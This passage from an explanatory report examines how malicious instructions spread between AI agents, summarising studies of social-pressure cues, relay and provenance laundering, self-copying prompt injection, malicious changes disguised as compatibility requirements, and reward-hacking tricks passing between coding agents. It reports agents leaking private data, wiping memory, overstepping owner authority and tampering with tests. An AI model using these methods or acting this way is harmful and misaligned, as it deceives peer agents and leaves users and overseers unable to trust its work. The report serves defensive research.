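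Such bugs help an attacker in different ways. If a message broker leaves a network port open without authentication, a stranger can write to the agents without first compromising one. A sandbox flaw lets a command that the receiver has agreed to run do more damage, though it doesn't help deliver the message. If agents can write to each other's settings, one agent can loosen the restrictions on the next. Vendors should fix all of these bugs, since each fix makes an attack harder or limits its damage.

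None of the fixes would have protected the deployment session. Even if the broker were closed to outsiders, the sandbox free of flaws and the settings locked, the documentation session would still be allowed to report a new procedure. The deployment session would still need its credentials to do its job, so a sandbox that let it deploy would have to let it use them. Fixing the bugs forces the attacker to go through an agent that has permission to send messages, which is harder than writing to an open port. But Friendly Fire needed only a few added files and a note in a README to mislead such an agent. The Hacker News also cites Agentjacking, an attack that planted a fake bug report in an error-tracking service and succeeded 85% of the time against agents including Claude Code and Cursor.

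Whether the remaining problem is a vulnerability depends partly on how the word is defined. AI Now calls it a flaw, yet says that its attack falls outside the security disclosure policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The label matters because a developer who treats the problem as an ordinary vulnerability will look for the affected versions and install the update. The Hacker News warns that this would be a mistake with Friendly Fire, because the report lists only the versions the researchers tested. A developer with a newer version still has to decide which sessions may read text from strangers, which may hold credentials, and whether the first group may send messages to the second.

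## Social pressure that makes a receiving agent comply

Social pressure is wording about people, deadlines or other agents that makes a receiving agent more likely to carry out a request, regardless of the request's merits. A compromised session can only send text to another session and can't force the receiving model to request a tool. In the 2025 experiment on 18 models, a bare command from another agent often worked. Against a more resistant receiver, an attacker can add a reason to comply, as a telephone fraudster might tell a clerk that the director has already agreed.

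The table lists six forms of pressure. The receiver is the deployment session from the earlier example, and a peer has asked it to run a script before a release.

| Form of pressure | What the receiver would need to know | Why it often can't find out |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claimed authority: the project's lead wants this | Whether the lead asked for it, and may decide it | It gets a session name and some text, and neither shows who made the decision |
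| Claimed prior approval: the user has already agreed | What exactly the user agreed to | The user's words are in the other session's conversation, which doesn't come with the message |
| Urgency: the release fails unless the script runs now | The real deadline and the cost of waiting | It may have no access to the failing system, and checking takes time |
| Appeal to the shared task: everyone's work depends on this step | Whether the step belongs to the developer's plan | Each session may hold only its own part of the plan |
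| Repetition after refusal | Whether anything has changed since the refusal | A new session has no record of the refusal, and new wording can make an old request look new |
| Agreement among sources: two sessions and a file all recommend it | Whether the sources reached that view separately | Files and messages rarely record what their authors had read |

Honest messages also mention user approvals, server failures and deadlines, so a receiving agent that rejected every message with these cues would be of little use. It could resolve most doubts by asking the developer, but people run agents in parallel partly to avoid such interruptions.

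### A benchmark and a live laboratory

Two studies from early 2026 give the most detailed evidence on these pressures. Both tested OpenClaw as a personal assistant that could run commands and edit files, not as a dedicated coding agent. Most of the requests came from people or documents, not from other agents.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLAWSAFETY*, built 120 test cases across five kinds of professional work, including software engineering and running servers. In each case, an agent comes across one piece of planted text in a skill file (instructions that the agent loads as standing procedure), in an email that appears to come from a trusted colleague, or on a web page. The agent spends 45 turns on ordinary tasks before it encounters the text. The user then asks for summaries, drafts and checklists, which give the agent many chances to disclose a secret or repeat a false value.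 An attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole harmful action in at least two of three runs.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the attack succeeded on OpenClaw. The last row is the plain average of the five models.

| Model | All cases | Web page | Email | Skill file |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: | --: |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 72.5 |
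| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8 | 45.0 | 60.0 | 77.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 60.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Average | 59.7 | 43.0 | 60.5 | 75.5 |

The order was the same for all five models, with skill files the most dangerous and web pages the least. A peer's message is probably closest to the colleague's email, since it comes from a known sender about current work, but Wei and colleagues didn't test peer messages. The researchers revised their attacks until they worked, going through 23 designs for web pages, so the differences in rates partly reflect how good each set of attacks had become, as well as trust.

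The order may also depend on the harness. Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 on two other harnesses, bringing the total to 2,520 runs. On one, Nanobot, emails succeeded 62.5% of the time and skill files 50%. However, the percentages for these two harnesses are consistent with 72 cases, not 120, so a different mix of cases could explain some of the change.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a much looser experiment with six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, four using Kimi K2.5 and two using Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email, lasting memory, unrestricted use of the command line and accounts on Discord, a chat service. Each had an owner, who had set it up and held authority over it. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave. The paper describes eleven cases that exposed problems and five in which the attack failed.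 It gives no failure rates because the experiment was meant to show that certain failures can happen.

### Authority and prior approval

Often the researchers didn't need to claim any authority. A researcher who didn't own the two Opus agents, Doug and Mira, asked them to list directories, create files and transfer data, and they complied with most of the requests. The agents mainly refused requests that looked harmful. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give a stranger a Social Security number contained in an email, but when the stranger asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent its text without removing the number.

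A false identity gave an attacker far more control. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where Ash had already become suspicious, it compared the account's permanent ID with the owner's and refused. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, where Ash had no record of its earlier suspicion and took the researcher for its owner. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and let the researcher reassign administrative access.

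Claude Code makes it harder to fake a sender's name because its harness, not the message's author, supplies the name. But the name only identifies a session. A developer can call a session "release-manager" without giving it authority over releases, and a compromised session keeps its name.

Wei and colleagues found that an agent disclosed more secrets when the sender's name was familiar. They tested Sonnet 4.6 on eight server-management cases, planting five secret values in each workspace. When the workspace identified colleagues by name, so that a planted email's sender matched a known person, the agent disclosed all 40 values. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles, it disclosed 19. The sample is small, but the attack text was the same in both versions.

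A sender's higher rank didn't reliably make the agent comply. In the financial cases, a request from the treasurer succeeded where one from the chief financial officer failed, apparently because the treasurer handled the payments. Automated messages did worse, and Sonnet always refused to send data to an unknown address. Wei and colleagues rank the senders only roughly and give no success rates. The treasurer's request was also more specific than the chief financial officer's, so the wording may explain part of the difference. If agents do judge whether a request fits the sender's job, a peer on the same project is more convincing than a distant supervisor.

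An agent can make a request seem to have the user's authority by claiming that the user already approved it. Claude Code's harness won't accept that claim as an answer to a permission prompt. But if the receiver's rules already allow the action, no prompt appears, and a false report that "the user agreed to this" can still influence the model.

Asking for confirmation doesn't help if the agent asks the wrong person. A researcher who wasn't Ash's owner wanted it to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email setup and twice asked the researcher for approval. It then carried out the reset without consulting its owner, who lost the use of the agent's email. The original message remained on the provider's server.

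In case study 12, an agent refused a researcher's request to publish a fake system announcement on a simulated version of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The announcement contained encoded instructions telling any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning about lost data. The agent decoded the text, identified the attack and refused even when the researcher claimed to be authorised to test it. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

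The researcher then typed fake settings and administrator tags to try to obtain other forbidden material, and the agent refused through more than 14 variations of the tags. All these requests came from a person, so the case doesn't show how the agent would have responded to another agent.

Ash complied, however, when a researcher again used the display-name trick to pose as its owner. The researcher made up a man who was supposedly threatening the owner and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its full contact list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook. This attack used a plausible sender and plain language, while the attack in case study 12 relied on official-looking formatting and hidden code. The content also differed, so the two cases can't isolate the effect of the sender, but they show that refusing a crude broadcast is weak evidence that an agent would refuse a believable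 one.

### Urgency and shared work

Urgency can make a receiver skip a check it would otherwise make. In one of the Discord cases, a researcher blamed Ash for a privacy mistake, told it time was running out and asked for a table of recent emails in an exact format. Ash returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the full text of nine unrelated emails. Because the researcher combined blame, time pressure and a precise technical request, nobody can tell which mattered most.

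The first twelve web page designs by Wei and colleagues displayed false figures, and all of them failed because the agents used the figures in local files instead. A later design didn't dispute the local figures but warned that using them posed a serious legal or security problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a false report that the authorities had frozen an account, and switched to the attacker's replacement account. Local files couldn't expose the lie because it concerned a decision made elsewhere. Mild warnings failed, and severe warnings on every page at once also failed because they made the agents suspicious.

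A peer can create the same difficulty by reporting that a security team has withdrawn an access key. The deployment session may find the key in its files and confirm that it works, but neither check shows whether the security team has decided to withdraw it.

Agents were more likely to comply with requests that fit their current work than with requests for something new. Wei and colleagues report that agents would include an extra value in a summary they were already writing, but refused to forward a file of secrets to a personal address. This is a problem for messaging between coding agents, because peers mostly write about work the receiver is already doing.

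An agent may also be more likely to accept planted text phrased as a statement than as a command. In three server-management cases on similar web pages, Sonnet 4.6 resisted two alerts containing instructions to update a record, although it repeated the attacker's value in one of its warnings. It accepted a third alert that only described a mismatch, and copied the false finding into a report for a vice-president. Wei and colleagues conclude that statements bypass the defences that commands trigger. Three cases are too few to support such a general rule, particularly as the alerts also differed in content. But the result suggests that a defence against suspicious commands could miss a false status report, the most ordinary kind of message between sessions.

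Agents may be at greater risk in long sessions. On eight financial cases, Sonnet's failure rate rose from 50% in 10-turn conversations to 77.5% in 64-turn ones, and GPT-5.1's rose from 75% to 95%. The researchers attribute this to agents absorbing the team's habits and relationships as they work, and then following instructions from within the team more readily.

An appeal to a joint project can work without a deadline. One researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write a "constitution" for running its Discord server, in a document the researcher could still edit. The researcher later added special days with their own rules. When reminded to check the document, Ash followed the new rules and emailed another agent to try to make it shut down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned.

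Under this pressure, Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or destroyed files in the benchmark, whereas GPT-5.1 did each in roughly 60% of the relevant cases. But Sonnet disclosed protected data in 65% of the cases that tested for this.

### Repetition after refusal

Ash once published the names of six researchers without their consent, and one of them complained. Ash apologised and offered to remove the name. The researcher rejected each offer as inadequate, and Ash kept conceding more. It deleted names and descriptions from its memory, showed the researcher what it had removed and finally agreed to leave the server. It refused to show the researcher its whole memory file or to erase the file completely. Ash's owner then told Ash that the server belonged to Ash, and Ash agreed to stay.

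Persistence alone doesn't explain this outcome, because the agent in case study 12 held out through more than a dozen attempts. Another agent kept refusing to forge an email's sender, even as a researcher called the request an experiment, then an exercise, then harmless. In Ash's case, the complaint was true, and each new demand looked like part of fixing a real mistake. Shapira and colleagues suggest that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress left Ash unable to tell when it had done enough.

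A coding agent that has been denied an action can ask another agent to perform it. Anthropic instructs Claude never to ask another session for an action that its own session has denied or blocked, and to return to the user instead. A compromised model may ignore that instruction, and the receiver can't see what happened in the sender's session. The sender can also try several peers in turn, none of which has a record of the others' refusals.

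Agents can close this gap by sharing their experience. A researcher sent both Doug and Mira a request to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. Both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, where Doug warned Mira that the researcher was using the same approach on both of them, and Mira said it would stop complying. This is one of the few cases in the study where a peer's message clearly changed an agent's stated policy, and the change was an improvement. Mira could check part of the warning against its own record of the conversation.

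### Agreement among sources

Comparing sources was one of the agents' better defences in the benchmark, but it failed when the researchers planted the same false information in several places. They first gave an agent a fraudulent bank routing number in a single email. The agent compared it with five local files, which agreed with each other, and flagged the email as likely fraud. The researchers then put the number in a file and had the email refer to it, but the agent rejected that file because it disagreed with the others. Finally, they planted the number in two sets of meeting notes, an audit record, a list of payees and a casual reminder from a colleague. The agent found that these five sources agreed and accepted the number.

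This result comes from the development of the test cases, so it has no success rate. The final version also made the change look like something the team had discussed weeks earlier, which may have helped as much as the number of sources. Planting text in five places takes more access than the benchmark's rules allow, since they limit the attacker to one channel. A stranger who can only file a bug report couldn't do it alone, but a compromised coding session could, because it can edit several project files and then message a peer about them.

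The peer would see five sources when there is only one. In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both correctly rejected the email, but they checked it by asking the Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true. Each also treated the other's agreement as further support, though it added little because both had relied on the same account.

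Controlled experiments on conformity test how a model's answers change when it sees other participants' answers, using short-answer questions rather than coding tasks. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the gap in ten sentences, 100 times per sentence, to show which words it preferred. It then chose between two candidate words (plus two fillers), first alone and then after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other participants had all picked the word it chose less often. They measured the conformity shift, which is the share of trials in which the model picked the group's word after seeing the group's answers, minus the share in which it picked that word alone.

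A single participant shifted the model's choices by 22 percentage points on average when the group's word was one the model sometimes wrote unprompted. Ten participants shifted them by 49 points, hardly more than five did. When the model had never written the word but it was close in meaning to the model's favourite, ten participants produced a shift of 30 points, and the shift was zero for words with a very different meaning.

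These numbers suggest that plausibility matters more than group size. An attacker with one compromised session and a reasonable-looking request may do better than one with ten sessions and an absurd request. The numbers don't measure gullibility, because following the group isn't necessarily a mistake when several words fit a sentence.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on nine sets of tasks, showing them seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. Each question had one correct answer, so yielding to the peers was clearly an error. When the peers were unlabelled, the models abandoned their own answer for the peers' in 13.3% of trials. The rate rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. An arbitrary division into blue and green groups was enough to produce both effects.

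Claude Code's label identifies the sender as another session, which resembles a sign of shared membership and so might raise compliance a little. In the study, such a sign added only about three points to conformity, and most of that effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning also halved conformity to the unlabelled group, to 6.7%. Coding agents often reason before they act, so the rates for immediate answers may overstate their risk.

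A single correct peer did not reliably reduce conformity in these experiments. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, a correct peer from the same group left conformity almost unchanged, at 16.4%, and one from the other group raised it to 21.4%. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) found mixed results with older models in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*. Llama3-70B's conformity fell from 69.9% to 32.6% when the majority shrank from six agents to three, but in another setting Qwen2-72B conformed more after one of six agents dissented. Doug's objection may have worked because it gave Mira a reason that Mira could check, whereas the dissenting peers in these experiments gave only an answer.

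### Where the human analogy breaks down

People who study fraud call such methods social engineering. The term describes these attacks well, but it doesn't imply that the agents feel pressured. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou borrow terms from social psychology but state that they do not claim a model experiences social pressure. Shapira and colleagues likewise use words such as "believed" only as shorthand for behaviour.

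Models learn from human writing, in which people often do what a colleague with a deadline asks, and further training rewards helpful responses. A message worded like such a request can therefore make an agent more likely to comply, without the agent feeling any fear or embarrassment. Some of the social cues are also real evidence. Five independent records are usually more reliable than one, and a colleague who handles payments usually knows more about them than a stranger does. Attackers exploit an agent's reasonable trust in such evidence by faking it.

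Human results are a poor guide to how strongly social pressure affects models, and sometimes to the direction of the effect. Soffer and colleagues compare their models with people in a 1990 experiment. The people's conformity rose from 32% to 58% when the wrong answer came from their own group, a far larger increase than the models showed. In Solomon Asch's experiments, one ally who gave the correct answer reduced people's conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but an ally from the models' own group barely changed their conformity.

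Unlike a clerk, who remembers turning away an impostor, an agent may have no record of its refusal when the same person tries again elsewhere. Ash rejected a false owner in one channel but obeyed the same person in another, because the second conversation began without the first one's history. A new coding session also won't know about an earlier refusal unless an agent or the developer has saved a note.

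## How an instruction is relayed from agent to agent

Relay is the step in which an agent passes a malicious instruction on to another agent. It is distinct from reach (the instruction arrives) and adoption (the agent acts on it). An agent can adopt an instruction without relaying it, in which case the chain ends there. In the earlier example, the deployment session might run the contributor's script and tell no one. The company would lose its credentials, but no other session would be compromised.

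An agent can also relay an instruction without following it. Suppose a cautious session leaves the script alone but mentions the new "required check" in a status report to three peers. A count of harmful actions would record no failure in that session, even though it passed the instruction to three more agents. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, counts a hop only if the agent both carries out the attacker's action and plants an equivalent instruction for the next agent. In its experiment, the agent had to send out the machine's network address and plant the instruction in new test code, the only thing it shared with the next agent.

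### Copies, restatements and requirements

The simplest way to relay an instruction is to copy it word for word. The copy keeps every part, including any request to pass it on. But it also keeps any odd wording that a filter or model might flag, and an investigator who finds one copy can search the logs for the rest.

Models don't always copy attack text accurately when they relay it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied personal assistants that affected each other only through documents their users exchanged. The assistants summarised, paraphrased or left out parts of the attack text, both when they saved it to memory and when they wrote it into a new document. The researchers got around this by having each assistant remember only the attacker's goal and an instruction to send new documents through an outside service, which inserted a fresh copy of the full text. Chains in the larger simulations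 then extended to eight hops. The method fails if the assistant can't send documents to unknown services.

Coding agents restate an instruction in their own words more often than they copy it verbatim. Claude Code sessions normally restate instructions because the sending model composes every message to another session.

An instruction can weaken as agents restate it. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that errors accumulated when models repeatedly translated a text back and forth between languages. Chains with more languages or models often distorted the text more, while tighter prompts and less random output reduced the distortion. Agents restating a malicious instruction can drop a file path, the exact form of a command or the request to tell other agents, and any of these losses may stop the instruction from spreading. An instruction is more likely to survive if it still works when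 only its general meaning is passed on.

Restating an instruction can also remove signs of where it came from. In a hypothetical example, one session reports, "A comment from a new contributor says releases now need this script." The next session tells a third, "Releases now need this script." The shorter version accurately summarizes the request, but the third session can no longer tell that it came from a new contributor. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this "provenance loss" and uses "laundering" for the further step in which the text seems to have more authority than its origin justifies. According to the survey, checking the wording later can't recover the source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a laundering attack can survive a filter that deletes typical injection phrases, because the harm comes from the text's false authority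 rather than any particular phrase.

A warning attached to a message can be lost as agents relay it, even without an attacker's help. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) gave models a claim that an action was authorised, with a warning that nobody had verified it. Models that wrote summaries lost the warning completely in 10–13% of cases, and models that compressed notes for storage lost it in 36–90%, depending on the model. Hu then asked other models, acting as safety monitors, to approve or refuse 40 risky actions. Without the warning, approval rose from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B.

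A better summariser preserved wording about the claim's status 98% of the time instead of 59%, but the monitors at the end of the process still approved 43–48% of the risky actions, compared with at most 4% when they saw the original label. Hu mostly used small models, so current coding agents may do better.

*Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested coding agents more directly. These agents summarize long conversations to free space in the context window. The researchers planted an instruction to leave a folder alone, then gave the resulting summary to a fresh agent and asked it to plan a task that required editing a file in that folder. The agent avoided the file in 98% of plans if the instruction had come from the user, 92% if it had come from a tool's output, and 6% if there was no instruction. Each condition had only 48 plans, but it clearly made little difference whether the instruction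 came from the user or a tool. An attacker could use such an instruction to keep a reviewing agent away from a file that contains a backdoor.

Finally, an instruction can look like an ordinary technical requirement. An attacker who wants to weaken a security check can write that another module will fail unless the check accepts a certain value. This message has no suspicious wording to filter out, and a careful agent will probably restate it accurately because the details matter for the code. The attacker may not need to ask agents to pass it on, since agents that share a codebase are supposed to tell each other about changes that affect them. Once an agent has written the requirement into the code, others can pick it up by reading the file.

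### Prompt Infection and later work

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024) showed that a piece of text could spread through a group of cooperating agents by getting each one to copy it. Lee and Tiwari hid the text in an email, a PDF or a web page. It contained wording to make an agent abandon its task, new tasks for agents with particular tools, a space for collecting data, and a request to repeat the whole text.

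The agents worked in sequence: the first read the outside document, and others with roles such as strategist, summariser, editor and writer refined the result. To steal data, the attack needed at least three agents: one to read the document, one to look up private records and add them to the text, and one to write code to send them out. The attacker could therefore combine the abilities of several agents after reaching only the first.

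Lee and Tiwari compared this self-copying attack with a version that didn't copy itself. In that version, the first agent repeated an order to the second, but without an instruction to pass it on. When agents saw only part of the earlier agents' message history, the non-copying version rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying attack still spread to later agents, although it succeeded about 20% less often than when all the agents shared the full history.

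Copying mattered less when agents shared a history, because later agents could read the original text. It raised the attack's success rate on GPT-4o by only about 14% for scams, malware and manipulated content. For data theft with more than three agents, the version without copying did about 8% better on average, probably because each agent had less to do.

The experiment also suggests that a more capable model can relay an injected instruction more reliably. When attacks on GPT-4o failed, the model had usually ignored them. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo more often failed because the model made an error or did nothing, and it was more likely to copy the instruction incompletely. Training a model to be accurate and follow instructions could therefore help an attacker once the model starts following the injected one.

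In a separate simulation, agents in a small town met in random pairs and talked. The text reached every agent in an average of 4.7 turns when the town had ten agents and 6.3 turns when it had twenty. But this depended on an extra line that caused the model rating each agent's memories to give the text the highest importance. Without that line, the agents stopped retrieving the text and the spread ended after three turns.

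Lee and Tiwari also tried labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it. The label alone reduced the attack's success by only 5%. The label and special symbols that separated agents' text from the user's together stopped every attack, but the researchers had written those attacks by hand and did not run an automated search for ones that would get through.

Later studies changed parts of this simple setting. *Share-Borne AI Virus* removed direct messages, *CARI* had coding agents plant the instruction in test code, and *AgentWorm* (2026) followed attacks over several hops between persistent agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) compared entry points in one system and found that attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time, while instructions hidden in an outside service's response succeeded 44% of the time.

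### A malicious change presented as a compatibility requirement

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AECP*, ran the test that most closely resembles a team of coding agents at work. A leader divided the job of building a software library among three workers, all using Claude Opus 4.6 and sharing one workspace. The researchers compromised one worker at the start and told it to pass a malicious code change to its teammates. The test therefore covers what happens after the first agent is compromised, not how easily an agent can be compromised.

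They built 20 cases from five families of change:

- turning off a safeguard
- skipping validation, the code that checks whether data is acceptable
- letting input pass through unchanged
- adding a local destination for trace records, which log what the program does
- adding a hidden option to a function

In every case, the compromised worker was to say that other modules needed the change for compatibility. None of the changes sent data over a network, so a worker that checked only for stolen data leaving the machine would have found nothing.

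The researchers measured whether the instruction reached another worker and whether that worker put the malicious change into its own code. They compared a team that could exchange free-form messages with one that could communicate only through structured records, which the harness delivers and partly checks. Both teams had the same model, compromised role and malicious change.

| | Free-form messages | Structured records |
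| :-- | --: | --: |
| Instruction reached another worker | 19 of 20 cases (95%) | 0 of 20 |
| Another worker adopted the change | 8 of 20 cases (40%) | 0 of 20 |

The 40% is the share of cases in which adoption occurred at least once in three runs, not the chance that a message succeeds. Xue and colleagues ran 20 cases, and the eight positive ones could include anywhere from 8 to 24 successful runs out of 60, so the rate per run lies between 13% and 40%. If every run had the same independent chance, a rate of about 16% would produce the reported result. The chance per message could be lower still, because a worker can send several messages in a run and has two teammates who might comply. By the same reasoning, the instruction reached another worker in 32% to 95% of runs.

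Even the lowest of these figures would be serious for a team that builds software every day, since one adopted change can leave a lasting vulnerability in the product. But with only 20 cases, the true rate for similar attacks could differ a lot from the measured one. The test also covers just one hop. The researchers ordered the compromised worker to relay the instruction and don't report how often a worker that adopted the change then passed it on, so we can't tell whether a cascade would have followed.

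The results for structured records are zero because the compromised worker tried to send a message and the system had no way to send one. Xue and colleagues point out that a compromised worker could instead put an instruction in a structured record or in the shared code, which they didn't test. The experiment shows that removing free-form messages stops an attack that depends on them. It is weaker evidence about how the system would handle an attacker who knew about the structured records, since that attacker would presumably use them instead.

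### One message on a platform of 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a person and ran on a version of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-5. A timer woke the agents every few minutes to post in forums, send private messages, trade and vote on each other's posts. The agents had weeks of shared history and could contact each other without human involvement, though they weren't a coding fleet.

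In one test, an attacker sent one agent a single message, presented as a game. It asked the agent to look up its user's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions. The agent did all of this, and so did the next one. The message passed through all six agents in the test group, with each agent choosing its own target.

The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes. It stopped only when the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. By then, all six agents had given up their data, and the message had caused more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' users had to pay for. The test included only six agents, so the result doesn't show that one message could have taken over the whole platform.

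In another test, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously, and prompted a few more to support the post. The discussion grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented their own evidence. One agent that called the thread a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes. The agents made the claim more convincing as they spread it, and nothing in the thread pointed to the attacker.

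A third attack used three fake agents with official-sounding names. Each wrote separately to the same victim about an invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. As with the planted bank routing number, all the sources that agreed came from one attacker. Many agents complied. One listed five of its private contacts with summaries of their conversations, and another added text from the attacker to its own system prompt.

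The remaining attack shows most clearly how restating an instruction hides where it came from. The attacker told an agent called Charlie that it was the "onboarding buddy" for another agent, Bob, and should ask about Bob's setup. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding the message, which made the brief request more believable and left out the attacker. Over five messages, Bob disclosed its user's disability accommodation, medical schedule, pharmacy and emergency contact, and Charlie reported them to the attacker.

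A few agents rejected the fake audit, and one remarked that "a chorus is not a credential." Another began posting security warnings, although its instructions contained only a general request to protect its user's data. A third wrote a statement of privacy principles that became one of the platform's most popular posts. Other agents later repeated the statement's wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

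The warnings spread through the same channels as the attacks, much as Doug's warning changed Mira's behaviour in the smaller Discord experiment. This is encouraging, but Microsoft Research doesn't report refusal rates before and after the post, and only a small number of agents developed these habits. Relying on this effect also carries a risk, since the smear campaign began as a false warning.

### Spread without an attacker

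A harmful practice can also spread without a planted instruction. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied reward hacking, in which a model learns to get a high score without doing the intended task. A coding agent can do this by interfering with the tests so that wrong code appears to pass.

To create agents that did this, the researchers first trained models on synthetic documents about how the testing software works, then rewarded them for passing tests that could be tricked. The prompts did not ask the agents to cheat. One agent, based on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly added a settings file that made failed tests appear successful. Another, based on Gemma-3-12B, mostly ended the test program early with a signal that meant success. The researchers confirmed a hack only if the code contained a known trick, passed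 the weak tests and failed a stricter check.

They then gave 14 other models examples of a cheating agent's code from different tasks and asked each model to solve a new task. In another experiment, the cheating agent wrote plans in plain language for other models to implement, and revised the plans after seeing the results. The table shows results for some models, with the Qwen-based agent as the source. The figures for code are the percentage of submissions with a confirmed hack after the model had seen ten examples, and those for plans are the percentage of problems on which the model submitted at least one hack.

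| Model receiving the code or plan | From code | From plans |
| :-- | --: | --: |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7 | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 19.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 24.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | Not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 40.9 |

A small model could therefore pass the trick to much stronger ones. Plans from an honest planner led to hacks on at most 1% of problems. The two columns measure different things, so their values aren't directly comparable, but the models rank very differently in each. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the trick from code but was among the most likely to follow it in a plan, so a model's resistance to one channel is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to another.

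The form of the trick also affected how widely it spread. The Gemma-based agent's method, a command to end the program, spread less from code, reaching 18.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that this command has no apparent connection to the task, while a settings file looks like a normal part of a test system. This fits the idea that an instruction spreads more easily when it resembles an ordinary technical requirement.

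Some models with low hack rates on the first attempt used hacks more often when they were shown that their code had failed and could try again. With the same source and ten examples, GPT-5.5 used a hack in 24.9% of the cases that had initially failed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 19.2%.

The researchers also built chains in which each agent learned from code that the previous agent had submitted. The original cheating agent contributed only at the start of each chain. Across all tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks, but on hard tasks the hacks persisted in some chains. In chains that began with the Gemma-based agent's trick, Gemini 3.1 Pro used the trick more and more and added comments defending it. These comments became more common and more persuasive along the chain.

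This is the opposite of the broken-telephone effect. A likely reason is that the researchers handed on only submissions that passed the weak tests, which favored working tricks over honest failures. Code from the sixth link in a Gemini chain also influenced other models more than code from the original Gemma-based agent did. With ten examples and a chance to revise, Qwen3-235B's rate was 79.1% with the Gemini code and 16.1% with the Gemma code. However, Gemini is a stronger model than Gemma, so the better justifications may not explain the whole difference.

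Hu and colleagues derive a simple condition for growth when hacks are still rare:

R = kθ / u

Here k is the number of examples each agent reads, θ is the chance that it adopts the trick when exactly one example contains it, and u is its chance of passing the tests when no example contains it. If a small fraction x of the available code contains the trick, an agent sees it about kx of the time and adopts it with chance θ. Code with the trick then makes up about kxθ/u of the new code that passes. The fraction of code with the trick grows if R = kθ/u is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

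For example, with five examples and a 10% chance of adoption, R is about 0.6 for an agent that passes 80% of the tasks honestly, but 2 for one that passes only 25%. Hacks spread more easily on hard tasks because agents have fewer honest solutions to choose as examples. The formula assumes that agents choose examples at random and never invent the trick themselves, which may not be true in a real fleet.

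The researchers deliberately created the conditions in which the first agents learned the trick, but no attacker designed it and no message asked an agent to spread it. Keeping strangers' text out of the fleet wouldn't have helped. A complete record of the code's origins would have led to another of the developer's own agents, so the code itself needs checking. Asking agents to review their own work made hacks less common for every model tested, but most models still produced some. Separate reviewing agents blocked most hacks but also rejected some honest solutions. Most of these reviewers let more hacks through when they could see that the code had passed the tests.

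## How an instruction survives into later sessions

Closing every session may not end a cascade, because the files the agents wrote stay on disk. Suppose the documentation session in the earlier example had also added the contributor's "required check" to the project's standing instructions. Even if the developer discovered the theft and closed every session, the next session would read the check as one of its rules and run the script again.

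Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways planted text can come back. It can sit in a document or an email until a search or a task brings it up, which may never happen, or it can sit in a memory that the application loads every time. Their list includes seven attacks on coding assistants from 2025, three of which used the second method.

### Which copies carry the most authority

An agent in a later session can find the instruction in several places, and it gives some of them more authority than others. The table starts with the place that has the most authority.

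| Where the copy is | When a later session meets it | Why it has force |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Settings and permission rules | At the start of every session | The harness applies them, whatever the model makes of them |
| Standing instructions | At the start of every session | The model takes them for the developer's own rules |
| Skills | When a task calls for one | The model follows them as an established procedure |
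| Saved notes | At the start, or when a search finds them | The model treats them as background knowledge |
| Code, tests and documents | When a task requires them | The model needs them to do its work |

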